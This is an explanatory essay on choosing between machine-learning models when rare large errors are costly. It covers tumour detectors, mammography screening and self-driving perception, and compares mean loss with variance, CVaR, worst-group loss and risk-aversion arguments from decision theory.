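# Average performance or reliability: choosing a learned model when rare large errors are costly, in medical detection and self-driving

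## The choice, and what mean, variance and tail refer to

A learned model is a computer program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer. Hospitals use such models to look for tumours on scans, and self-driving cars use them to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. People usually choose between two models by running both on the same cases and taking the one with the better average score. This works well when all errors are about equally serious, but in medicine and driving they are not. A tumour outline that is a millimetre off takes a radiologist a few seconds to correct, while an overlooked tumour may kill the patient. So a model with the better average score can still be the worse choice if a few of its errors are very serious.

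### Two detectors

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that outline tumours, A and B. Their results, which are invented, are shown below. A draws an excellent outline on 980 of 1,000 scans but marks mostly healthy tissue on the other 20. B is a little less exact than A on nearly every scan, but even its worst outlines are roughly in the right place.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
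| Usual result | Dice score 0.92 on 980 scans | Dice score 0.89 on 998 scans |
| Poor results | Dice score 0.10 on 20 scans | Dice score 0.60 on 2 scans |
| Mean Dice score | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| Mean loss (1 minus Dice score) | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| Standard deviation of the loss over scans | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| Mean loss on the worst 20 scans | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The Dice score measures how much the model's outline overlaps the reference outline. It is twice the area they share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines that each enclose 100 pixels and share 90 of them score 0.90. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

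The 1,000 scans are the test set, meaning cases that the developer kept out of training and for which somebody (here a radiologist) has recorded the right answer. The loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output is on one case. If the loss is one minus the Dice score, an outline that scores 0.92 has a loss of 0.08. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to make the loss on the training examples small (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025).

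The mean loss is the sum of the losses divided by the number of cases. Variance is spread around the mean, computed as the average squared distance from it; the table gives its square root, the standard deviation, which has the same units as the loss. The tail is the small share of cases with the largest losses, for example the worst 2%, which for detector A are exactly the 20 failed scans. (The average loss within that share has a name of its own, conditional value at risk or CVaR.)

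Detector A's mean is better by 0.015, but B's loss in the tail is less than a sixth of A's. Which one the hospital should buy depends on how much harm an outline in the wrong place does compared with a small inaccuracy everywhere else. The hospital needs that information, which isn't in the table, to compare the detectors' expected harm.

Many detectors only raise an alarm, without drawing an outline. Their sensitivity is the share of diseased cases they flag, and their specificity is the share of healthy cases they clear. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial breast-cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The detector scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. With the alarm set to sound at 23 or above, it flagged 109 of the 130 cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening or within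 the following year, a sensitivity of 83.8%. It cleared 81.8% of the women without cancer.

The alarm threshold is the operating point, and moving it trades missed cases against false alarms. On the Siemens machines in the same study, raising the threshold from 23 to 37 on the same model lowered sensitivity from 90.5% to 87.8% and raised specificity from 76.9% to 87.6%. One detector may therefore seem more prone to missing cases than another when the two differ only in their thresholds.

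### Four spreads that people call variance

"Low variance" can refer to at least four different spreads, and the bad outcomes fall on different people in each.

The standard deviations in the table describe how one finished model's losses vary across many scans, with some losses far larger than others. The person whose case is in the tail bears the consequences. A hospital that puts 50,000 scans a year through detector A will see a yearly average close to the mean, but about 1,000 of its patients will get an outline in the wrong place. The buyer of a finished model is fully exposed to this spread because new cases arrive every day. In driving, a single case can be fatal. The National Academies report describes how an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's perception system had switched between classifying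 the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

Spread over training runs is mostly the developer's problem. Training starts from random numbers, so the same method and data produce a somewhat different model each time. A developer may have to discard a bad run, and a researcher who compares two methods on one run each may credit the wrong one. A hospital doesn't face this spread because it buys the model from a single run. The mammography system in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* had a fixed software version, preset thresholds and deterministic output, so the same images always produced the same recommendation. However, the run on sale may have been an unlucky one in the tail, and the developer's tests may have been too small to reveal it, in which case patients bear the consequences. *Performance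 across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that commercial models cleared by regulators receive regular software updates. If an update involves retraining, the buyer gets a model from a new run.

When a detector's performance varies across groups or sites, its errors are concentrated in some of them. In the Swiss study, at the common threshold of 23, the detector's sensitivity was 90.5% on both Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on Philips machines. Philips machines took a quarter of the mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and the detector did not flag. The mean of sensitivity and specificity would have given little warning of this, at 80.5% on Philips, 83.7% on Siemens and 84.0% on GE, because the detector gave Philips images low scores overall and so also raised few false alarms there. Lowering the Philips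 threshold to 16 raised sensitivity to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three. The Philips figures rest on only 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% runs from 48% to 81%. The simulation was retrospective, so it affected no woman's care, but in live use most of the missed cancers would have been among women at the Philips sites, solely because of where they went for screening.

A buyer with one site depends on the model's performance at that site, not on the spread across all sites. The published average may be a poor guide to that performance, though it isn't always. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services, and it maintained its performance at all five. But it flagged 10.9% of women for further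 tests when the images came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for an older Hologic machine.

The second phase of the same work showed spread over time in use. Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, using a threshold they had set with data from 2016. In the first two weeks or so, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the new images. After a threshold reset, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, with large swings from week to week. If the system had been making real decisions, women screened in those first weeks would have faced the unnecessary recalls, and the clinics would have had to find the appointments. Every buyer faces this spread,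 and no test before purchase can measure it fully, because the later cases do not exist yet.

The spread over cases contributes to the other two spreads that a buyer meets. The National Academies report points out that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The error rate then rises when the rare cases become more common, at another hospital or a few years later. Detector A fails on 2% of scans. If scans of that kind made up 10% of another hospital's work, A's mean Dice score there would be 0.838, compared with 0.889 for B, assuming B's mean stayed the same. The two means would be equal if such scans made up just under 4%. A hospital that cares only about the mean therefore still has a reason to look at the tail, unless it is confident that its patients resemble the test set.

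### The textbook variance, and good surprises

None of these four is the variance of the bias–variance decomposition, which students of statistics usually meet first. That decomposition concerns a training procedure and asks what would happen if the developer could draw a fresh training set many times and train a new model on each. For squared error, the average error on a given input then splits into three parts:

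expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The bias-variance decomposition considers all the models a training procedure could produce from different training sets. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Bias is the gap between the models' average prediction and the true value, and variance is how far their individual predictions scatter around that average. The most similar quantity is the spread across training runs, but a rerun from a new random starting point normally keeps the data fixed, while the decomposition lets the data change too. A single finished model has no variance in this sense. Low variance also doesn't imply safety. A procedure whose models always answer "no cancer", whatever the training data, has zero variance and misses every cancer. The familiar advice that simpler models have lower variance refers to this quantity, so a buyer can't use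 it to judge the tail.

Even when it measures the right spread, variance is awkward to minimise, because both unusually low and unusually high losses raise it. Suppose the developer of detector B improves it so that the loss falls from 0.11 to 0.03 on half of its usual scans and nothing else changes. No patient is worse off, but the variance over cases rises about elevenfold.

Two models can also have the same mean and variance but opposite tails. Suppose one has a loss of 0.20 on 90 scans out of 100 and 0.05 on the other ten, while another has a loss of 0.17 on 90 scans and 0.32 on the other ten. Both have a mean loss of 0.185 and a standard deviation of 0.045, but the first model's loss never exceeds 0.20, while the second's reaches 0.32 on one scan in ten. People who ask for a "low-variance" detector almost always mean one with few large errors, so it is better to ask for that directly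 and state how severe an error must be to count as large.

### Average case and worst case

The National Academies report is the fullest official account of the gap between machine learning's focus on average performance and safety engineers' concern with severe failures. It covers machine learning in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, as of the end of 2024. According to the report, learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average loss over the whole training set, but a safe system needs much lower error rates in situations that lead to more severe harm. The committee concluded that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use. It said that their statistical foundations "discount rare events" and that nobody can promise they will work equally well in all the conditions they meet.

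One of its members, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, said at a webinar about the report that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, "whereas in safety-critical systems we're worried about the worst-case accuracy", especially where a machine might hit a pedestrian or a worker (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

The report also quantifies the gap, comparing the 97.0% accuracy of the best vision model on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which it describes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The model's 3% error rate is 30 million times as high. The comparison is rough because an ImageNet error is a wrong label on one photograph, whatever its consequences, while safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. The committee's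 practical conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio. The National Academies expect no existing learning method to close the gap alone, and they want engineers to build systems that stay safe when a component errs, for instance by adding radar and lidar for when a camera-based recogniser fails.

"Worst case" is used loosely here, because nobody can list every possible input to a camera on a public road or guarantee the output on the worst one. The National Academies define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they count a system as safe when that risk is below a level that society tolerates. They propose that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and collect training data to reach a different accuracy in each. Testers then check each scenario separately, so good results on an empty motorway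 cannot make up for bad ones at the crossing.

The National Academies committee warns that a single model that has to hold up under every plausible mix of scenarios may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. It thinks developers will probably do better by mixing several models or switching between them as conditions change.

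## When a lower average is worth accepting

One argument holds that rare large errors need no special attention. If a hospital weights each error by the harm it does, serious errors already count for more, and the hospital can choose the model with the lowest weighted average, which is the expected harm. On this view, the mistake is to average the Dice score or the number of errors instead of the harm to patients.

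In a second invented example, a hospital has two detectors that only raise alarms. It runs both on the same 600 cancers, some slow-growing and some aggressive, and they raise the same number of false alarms on healthy patients.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing cancers missed | 54 | 65 |
| Aggressive cancers missed | 6 | 1 |
| All cancers missed | 60 | 66 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 89% |
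| Total cost | 54 + 6c | 65 + c |

If a missed slow-growing cancer counts as one unit of harm and a missed aggressive cancer counts as c units, the total harm is 54 + 6c for A and 65 + c for B. The totals are equal at c = 2.2. B is therefore the better choice, despite its lower sensitivity, if missing an aggressive cancer is more than 2.2 times as bad as missing a slow-growing one. At c = 10, the totals are 114 for A and 75 for B.

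The hospital in this example chooses B without being averse to risk. It still minimises an average, and B has the lower average once the right quantity is averaged. Most complaints about average performance in medicine are probably also about averaging the wrong quantity. Estimating c is hard, but the hospital only needs to know whether it is above or below 2.2.

Suppose the hospital decides that c is 2. Then A costs 66 and B costs 67, so choosing B takes a different sort of reason. One such reason is what Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls "pure" risk aversion, which means taking the safer option even though every unit of benefit or cost counts the same. Someone who takes £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300 isn't necessarily risk averse in this sense. They may get less benefit from the second and third hundred pounds than from the first, in which case they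 can still be maximising expected benefit. The hard question is whether a hospital or a car maker should ever accept a higher expected cost for fewer or milder disasters.

### Varshney's case against average loss

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argued that minimising average loss is not enough for safety. He defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves. Ordinary training deals only with risk, in his view, and not very well, for four reasons:

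- The training examples may come from different conditions than the cases the model later meets.
- Some kinds of case are so rare that the training set contains none, and the model's output on them then depends on assumptions built into the learning method.
- A model in use meets a limited number of cases, so the harm it actually does may be much higher than its long-run average.
- Loss functions usually measure prediction error, not human cost.

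Expected cost fully answers the complaint about loss functions, and Varshney's own definition of risk already contains the answer.

A small clinic has no special reason to prefer the model with the smallest maximum error, unless it is already averse to risk. Varshney wrote that maximum error matters more than average error if a model will only serve a handful of patients, and having few patients does make the result harder to predict. But each patient's expected harm is the same whether the clinic scans ten people or ten thousand, and a severe failure is less likely to occur among a few patients. A detector that fails on 2% of scans has an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten scans, and is almost certain to do so in a thousand.

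The two complaints about training data are the serious ones, because a hospital can't weight errors that its test never produced. Varshney's remedy is based on the safety margins that engineers build into bridges and boilers. The developer lists the conditions the model might meet and works out how much worse each candidate model does in each condition than the best model for that condition. The developer then picks the candidate whose largest shortfall is smallest.

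If difficult scans might make up either 2% or 10% of the hospital's work, Varshney's rule selects the steadier of the two outlining detectors from the earlier example, because it falls short of the other by at most 0.015 (at 2%), while the less reliable one falls short by 0.051 (at 10%). But the rule ignores how likely each condition is. The less reliable detector has the lower expected loss unless the chance of the 10% mix is above about 23%, yet the rule would reject it even if that chance were one in a thousand. The rule seems sensible when nobody can estimate the probability of the bad condition, but when somebody can, following it may mean accepting a higher expected loss.

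Varshney also divided applications into two types. Type A applications, such as diagnosis and prison sentencing, have grave consequences, few predictions and unrepresentative data. Type B applications, such as choosing the top news story on a web page, have trivial consequences and enormous amounts of data, and he thought average performance was good enough for them. Breast screening and driving fit neither type, because they have grave consequences and very large numbers of cases, so a developer of such a system has to check whether the data are adequate.

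Holland and Tanabe (2021) took the criticism further in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*. They treat the average as one of many properties of the distribution of losses, along with the median and the variance, and see no reason in principle to restrict learning to it. Their argument is persuasive when the loss is a prediction error, but when the loss is harm, the average has a use that the other properties lack, because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the expected total harm.

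Anyone who wants to depart from expected cost therefore needs a further reason. There are four common ones, and they are not equally good.

### Failures that many people share

If one model reads all the scans, a single flaw can affect every patient in the same week, whereas the mistakes of a thousand radiologists have many different causes and partly cancel out. A mild example occurred in the London screening trial by Kelly and colleagues, where one outdated threshold raised recall rates at both services at once.

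Suppose the model handles N cases, the loss on each has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the losses on any two cases is ρ. Then the variance of the total loss is

Var(total) = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The total harm from a model can differ from one year to the next. The variance of that total is the sum of σ² for each case and ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cases, where ρ is the correlation between the losses in two cases. For 1,000 cases with σ = 1, the standard deviation of the total is about 32 if errors are independent and about 105 if ρ is 0.01. For a million cases, the figures are 1,000 and about 100,000. As a model serves more people, the standard deviation of the average loss per case shrinks toward zero if errors are independent, but if they are correlated it never falls below σ√ρ, here a tenth of σ.

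Fairly ordinary doubt about a product can produce a correlation of about 0.01 between its users' outcomes, which is enough to make the total harm much less predictable when there are many users. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses two drugs that doctors might give to 1,000 people. One exposes each person to an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of cancer. The other has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of exposing everyone to a 1-in-100 risk. Both lead to one expected cancer, but for the uncertain drug the correlation between any two people's outcomes is 0.009, and the standard deviation of the number of cancers is 3.2 instead of 1.0. Users of a model with a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw are in the same position as people given the uncertain drug.

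The objection is that correlation between errors doesn't change the expected cost, which is N times the average loss whatever ρ is. If many simultaneous errors do extra damage, for instance because clinics run out of appointments, the hospital should include that damage in the cost. After that, correlation matters only to someone who wants the total cost to vary less. Even then, it favours detector B over detector A only if B's errors are less correlated, since either detector would serve everyone if the hospital bought it. Otherwise, it is a reason to introduce updates gradually or use several models.

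People do not always dislike shared fates, either. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available aircraft is defective. Schelling thought the family should fly together, because each member's chance of survival is the same either way and flying together nearly removes the risk of bereavement. By contrast, the American President and Vice President travel separately.

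### Losses that nobody can make good

Some argue that avoiding rare large errors justifies almost any loss in average performance, because the harm can be irreversible. An investor who loses money this year may earn it back next year, which is one reason to tolerate swings around a good average, but no later result can make up the loss to a patient who dies of an overlooked tumour.

However, a death from an isolated error is just as permanent as a death in a disaster. Permanence is a reason to set c high, which already favours detector B. It would justify more than a high c only if one large loss destroyed the ability to recover and many small losses did not.

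Rheinberger and Treich describe how the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certainty that 200 people die. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but Sunstein considered the risk of catastrophe worse. He argued that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, by Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, compares how losses accumulate in a population when many people die at once and when the same number die over a longer period.

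A cancer detector or a fleet of self-driving taxis is far below that scale. One severe crash could put a company out of business, but that loss would fall mainly on its shareholders. Passengers and patients would share in it only if a better model disappeared with the company.

### A tail that nobody has measured well

In the table above, detector A missed six aggressive cancers and detector B missed one. If both had the same true miss rate for aggressive cancers, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. At c = 10, more than half of A's estimated cost (60 of 114 units) comes from those six patients. The estimate of A's overall sensitivity is based on 60 misses and is much less uncertain. A cautious buyer might therefore prefer the model whose severe errors are better understood, even at a somewhat higher estimated cost.

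The obvious objection is that A's true rate of aggressive misses may be lower than six in 600 as well as higher, and a buyer willing to assign probabilities can average over the possibilities. For the two drugs, this gives one expected cancer each, so the doubt about the second drug makes no difference. Varshney acknowledged that some decision theorists treat all uncertainty this way, but he kept the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

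The uncertain option can even be the better one, because it offers a chance to learn that the steady option doesn't. If cancers appeared quickly, doctors could try the uncertain drug on some of the patients, withdraw it if it proved dangerous and otherwise keep a perfectly safe drug. The same reasoning would favour a model whose risk of rare large errors is uncertain, if its developer monitors it closely and can switch it off. The reasoning fails when the harm takes years to appear, as it may with an overlooked tumour, or when the first failure is already disastrous.

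A test set collected in easy conditions will leave out more hazards than it overcounts, and a hazard that never occurred in the test adds nothing to the estimated harm. Such a test will therefore usually underestimate the harm from rare large errors. Correcting the estimate upwards makes it more accurate, which is useful even to someone who is not risk-averse, and may well reverse a narrow choice between two models.

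### One disaster and a whole technology

Developers also worry that a single shocking accident could bring new rules or a loss of trust that affects every similar product. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) offer some support for this in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. Earlier analysts had proposed scoring an accident's societal impact by raising the number of deaths, N, to a power α, usually above 1 so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. Slovic and his co-authors argued that no function of the number of deaths was adequate, partly because people treat an accident as a signal about the future.

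The 2018 death in Tempe fits their account better than it fits any formula in N. One person died, so by number alone it would be equivalent to any other road death with a single victim. Yet a National Academies committee still discussed it in a report seven years later because of what it revealed about how the car's perception system worked.

If a backlash would delay a model that saves lives, the expected cost should include the lives lost to the delay, although estimating them is largely guesswork. However, Rheinberger and Treich report Sunstein's view that rich countries already spend too much on preventing unlikely, frightening events because politicians respond to public fear. A developer who designs around expected outrage builds the same distortion into the product.

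The argument also favors models whose harms go unnoticed. A detector that misses 66 cancers across 66 clinics is unlikely to make the news, while one that misses ten in a single week at one hospital might. The first is better for public trust but probably much worse for patients. And if an accident reveals that a model is more dangerous than regulators believed, stricter rules are a benefit, at least to the public.

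### Risk aversion over lives

Once the hospital or car maker has counted all these consequences, its only remaining reason to choose a model with a higher expected cost is that it wants the total harm to vary less. When the harm is death, that choice can mean accepting more expected deaths.

Thoma describes a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian while another car comes up behind in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing the two people in the other car. Thoma thinks many human drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who has to decide 100,000 such encounters at once can expect 300 deaths if the cars stay in lane and 200 if they change lanes, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more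 than 250. She argues that caution in each separate encounter looks unreasonable for the designer.

That near-certainty depends on her assumption that the encounters are independent, which is doubtful when the cars share a model. In the extreme case, one flaw decides the outcome of all 100,000 encounters together. Changing lanes then means a 0.1% chance of 200,000 deaths, and staying means a 0.3% chance of 100,000. The expected deaths are still 200 and 300, but most likely nobody dies under either policy, so the designer can no longer promise that changing lanes will almost certainly turn out better. Someone who still prefers to stay in lane accepts 100 more expected deaths to avoid any chance of 200,000.

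Economists who study public risk call this attitude catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich define it as a preference for the option with less spread in the possible number of deaths, when two options have the same expected number. The deaths don't have to share a time or place, so 50 fatal misses at 50 clinics after one bad software update could count as a catastrophe.

Such a preference can allow far more deaths than it prevents on average. Suppose a planner counts N deaths in one accident as N², and faces a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, but the expected weighted score is 10, the same as for ten separate accidents that each kill one person. The planner would therefore accept almost ten separate deaths to remove a risk of 0.1 expected deaths. Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, concluded that officials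 have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible and so should be neutral towards risk.

A preference for fairness can also conflict with avoiding large losses. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who judges options by the number of deaths and prefers to spread risk evenly across people must favour a more variable number of deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer illustrates this with 1,000 people. If two of them each face a 50% chance of death and the rest face none, the expected number of deaths is one and the worst outcome is two. Spreading the risk much more fairly, so that each person faces an independent 1-in-1,000 chance, keeps the expected number at one but raises the worst outcome to 1,000.

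A detector that missed every cancer at one clinic and none anywhere else would have a very predictable yearly total of missed cancers. A buyer who looked only at the spread of that total would count this in its favour, even though the detector would fail every woman with cancer at that clinic.

There are two objections to Keeney's conclusion. Rheinberger and Treich point out that his theorem assumes people's risks are independent. If sharing the risk more evenly also makes failures less correlated, a buyer may get both fairness and a smaller chance of many deaths at once. Linnerooth-Buyer objects that the framework considers only how many people die. People may also care about who controls the odds, and prefer a thousand separate risks to one coin toss for everybody. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) later widened the framework to include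 the fairness of both the process that exposes people to risk and the resulting deaths.

It is unclear whether the public is averse to catastrophes. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982), a reply to Keeney, reports a survey in which most people were averse to them. Asked to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk for each of them, 100 of the 118 respondents chose the certain death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 out of 53 people chose the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 such results, of which 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, three point towards aversion and three are mixed. In one London study, 67% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate Underground accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. Small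 changes in wording can reverse these answers to hypothetical questions, so they are poor evidence about what a designer ought to do. But they undermine the claim that a designer who accepts more expected deaths to avoid a disaster is following public opinion.

Official practice is divided. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it gives no extra weight to disasters. Several European countries also limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. A limit can be proportional, so that accidents killing 100 or more people must be ten times as rare as accidents killing ten or more. If the regulator requires them to be a hundred times as rare, it has adopted catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich consider such limits poorly grounded in theory. But a regulator that sets one must at least publish how much rarer large accidents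 have to be, while a developer who only promises to be "cautious about the tail" doesn't have to give a figure.

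## Ways to score the tail of a model's errors

Suppose a car maker is choosing between two models that estimate where pedestrians are. Model A is wrong by 0.1 m in 99% of cases and by 5 m in the other 1%. Model B is always wrong by 0.2 m. A 0.2 m error hardly matters, but a 5 m error can make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement. If the loss is the error in metres, A has the lower mean loss. All but one of the other common measures favour B.

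| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.149 | 0.2 | A |
| Mean plus variance over cases | 0.387 | 0.2 | B |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.08 | 0.2 | B |
| Worst-group mean, if A's large errors all occur at night and a tenth of cases are at night | 0.59 | 0.2 | B |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.2 | B |

### A penalty on the variance

The simplest way to score spread is to add a multiple of the variance over cases to the mean:

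score = mean loss + λ × variance

A's variance is 0.238 and B's is zero, so B has the better score if the weight λ is above about 0.21. The problem doesn't determine λ, and the effect of a given λ depends on the units of error. With errors in metres and a weight of 0.1, A has the better score, 0.173 against B's 0.2. If the developer records the same errors in centimetres and keeps the weight at 0.1, B has the better score, 20 against A's 253.

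A variance penalty can also choose a model that is never better than the alternative. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on every case, while another has an even chance of a loss of 0 or 1. The second model has a mean loss of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so with a variance weight of λ = 4 it scores 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5. The first model has the lower score of 1, so the penalty favors it, as it does for any λ above 2.

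Averaging the squared error avoids this, because reducing any error lowers the average. The model that always fails scores 1 and its rival 0.5, while A scores 0.26 and B 0.04. Squaring treats a 5 m error as 2,500 times as bad as a 0.1 m error. A car maker who roughly agrees with that weighting doesn't need a tail measure, because B already has the lower expected cost.

### VaR and CVaR

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a model exceeds in only a chosen small share of cases. For a share τ, it is the smallest number t for which at least 1 − τ of the losses are no larger than t. Model A's loss is 0.1 m in 99% of cases, so its VaR for the worst 5% is 0.1 m, and A looks twice as good as B. If A's rare errors grew from 5 m to 50 m, its VaR would still be 0.1 m, because VaR shows where the tail begins but not how bad the losses in it are. Ranking tumour-outlining models by the 5th percentile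 of their Dice scores is the same as ranking them by VaR, so it doesn't show how low the scores below that percentile are.

CVaR does take the size of the rare errors into account. To compute it, the developer averages the worst share of the losses on a test set, here the worst 5%. In a test set of 1,000 cases, that is 50 cases. If A makes exactly its expected number of large errors, ten of the 50 have a loss of 5 and forty have a loss of 0.1, so their average is 54/50, or 1.08. B's average is 0.2.

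Some papers define CVaR slightly differently. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the average of all losses at or above VaR. The two definitions agree when no two losses are equal, but here all of A's losses are at or above its VaR of 0.1, so the second definition would give the ordinary mean, 0.149. When many losses are tied, it is better to sort them and average the chosen worst fraction.

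There is also a formula for CVaR that needs no sorting:

CVaR = min over v of { v + (1/τ) × average of (L − v)₊ }

Here L is the loss on a case, and (L − v)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds v, or zero if it doesn't. For model A with τ = 5%, the expression in braces is 2.98 at v = 0, 1.08 at v = 0.1, 1.16 at v = 0.2 and 5 at v = 5. The minimum is at VaR, and its value is CVaR. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) credit the formula to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. The formula is useful in training because the expression is an ordinary average once v is fixed, and a training algorithm can adjust v along with the model.

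CVaR is also the highest mean loss the model could have if the mix of cases changed, provided that no case became more than 1/τ times as common as before. For the worst 5%, the limit is 20 times. If A's bad cases went from 1% to 20% of the total, its mean loss would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08, which equals its CVaR. A hospital or car maker can therefore use CVaR to guard against a change in the mix of cases, even if it isn't averse to risk. This approach is very pessimistic, since it assumes that the mix changes in the most harmful way the limit allows.

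CVaR also depends on the share chosen. With a share of 100%, it is the mean, and as the share approaches zero, it approaches the maximum. For a share τ of at least 1%, A's CVaR is 0.1 + 0.049/τ, so B has the better CVaR for any share below 49%. Almost any sensible share therefore favours B in this example, but when two models are closer, the developer could pick the share that favours the model they prefer, so it is better to fix the share before the test.

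Unlike the variance penalty, CVaR can't reject a model that is never worse than the alternative. A model that always fails and one that fails half the time both have a CVaR of 1 over the worst 5% of cases. This tie doesn't help in choosing between them, but it doesn't favor the worse model.

### Groups and the single worst case

Worst-group loss is a model's mean loss on the group of cases it handles worst. The developer must choose the groups beforehand, such as day and night, or the makes of mammography machine in the Swiss study. If all of A's large errors occur at night, and a tenth of cases are at night, A's mean loss at night is 0.59. If the same errors are spread evenly over day and night, its mean loss is 0.149 in both groups, and A scores better than B.

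CVaR for the worst 10% of cases is 0.59 in both situations. This is the highest mean loss that any group with a tenth of the cases could have, so it can be calculated without a list of groups. However, it may greatly overstate the loss in the groups people care about. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, warn that the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group loss.

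Löhr and colleagues prefer to measure the tail over all cases together. They argue that in safety-critical uses, large errors should be rare in the whole population, whatever their origin. That is reasonable for a car maker counting crashes. But CVaR has the same value whether A's failures fall on random pedestrians or only on those who walk at night, so it can't show whether harm is distributed unfairly. A hospital that knows which groups it is worried about should report both measures.

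The maximum is the largest loss in the test. It does not reflect how often large errors occur, so a model that errs by 5.1 m once in a million cases would rank below A. It also depends on the size of the test, because extra cases can raise the maximum but never lower it. A single case with a wrong reference answer can decide the ranking. CVaR is less sensitive to individual cases, but it is still calculated from the few cases in the tail and has a large sampling error.

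### Why right-or-wrong scoring isn't enough

CVaR adds nothing when every answer is simply right or wrong. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let the error rate be e. If e is at least τ, the worst share τ consists entirely of errors, and CVaR is 1. If e is smaller, that share contains all the errors plus some right answers, and the average is e/τ. In short:

CVaR = min(1, e/τ)

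When every loss is 0 or 1, the error rate e determines the whole distribution of losses, so a tail measure adds no information. For example, two detectors with error rates of 2% and 3% have CVaRs of 0.4 and 0.6 for the worst 5% of cases, and both have a CVaR of 1 for the worst 1%. Lowering the error rate never raises CVaR, so CVaR can tie two detectors but can't reverse their ranking by error rate. VaR can't reverse it either, because it is 0 when e is at most the tail fraction τ and 1 otherwise. The variance over cases, e(1 − e), also rises with the error rate as long as e is below one half.

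The hospital that chose between two alarm-raising detectors can use CVaR to distinguish them if it grades its losses by severity. Detector A missed fewer of the 600 cancers overall, but six of its misses were aggressive cancers, compared with one for B. If every miss counts the same, the worst 5% are 30 missed cancers for either detector, and both CVaRs are 1. If missing an aggressive cancer counts as 2, A is still narrowly better on average, but its CVaR is 1.2 and B's is 1.03. B has the better CVaR only because someone has judged one kind of miss to be worse than another. Worst-group loss can reverse a ranking by error rate without graded losses, but it requires knowing which group each case belongs to.

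Zhai and colleagues used the formula to prove that, among models that always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR of right-or-wrong loss. If that error rate is below τ, no such model with a higher error rate can match its CVaR. They called this "a very pessimistic result", because training these models for this kind of CVaR cannot beat ordinary training that succeeds in minimising the error rate.

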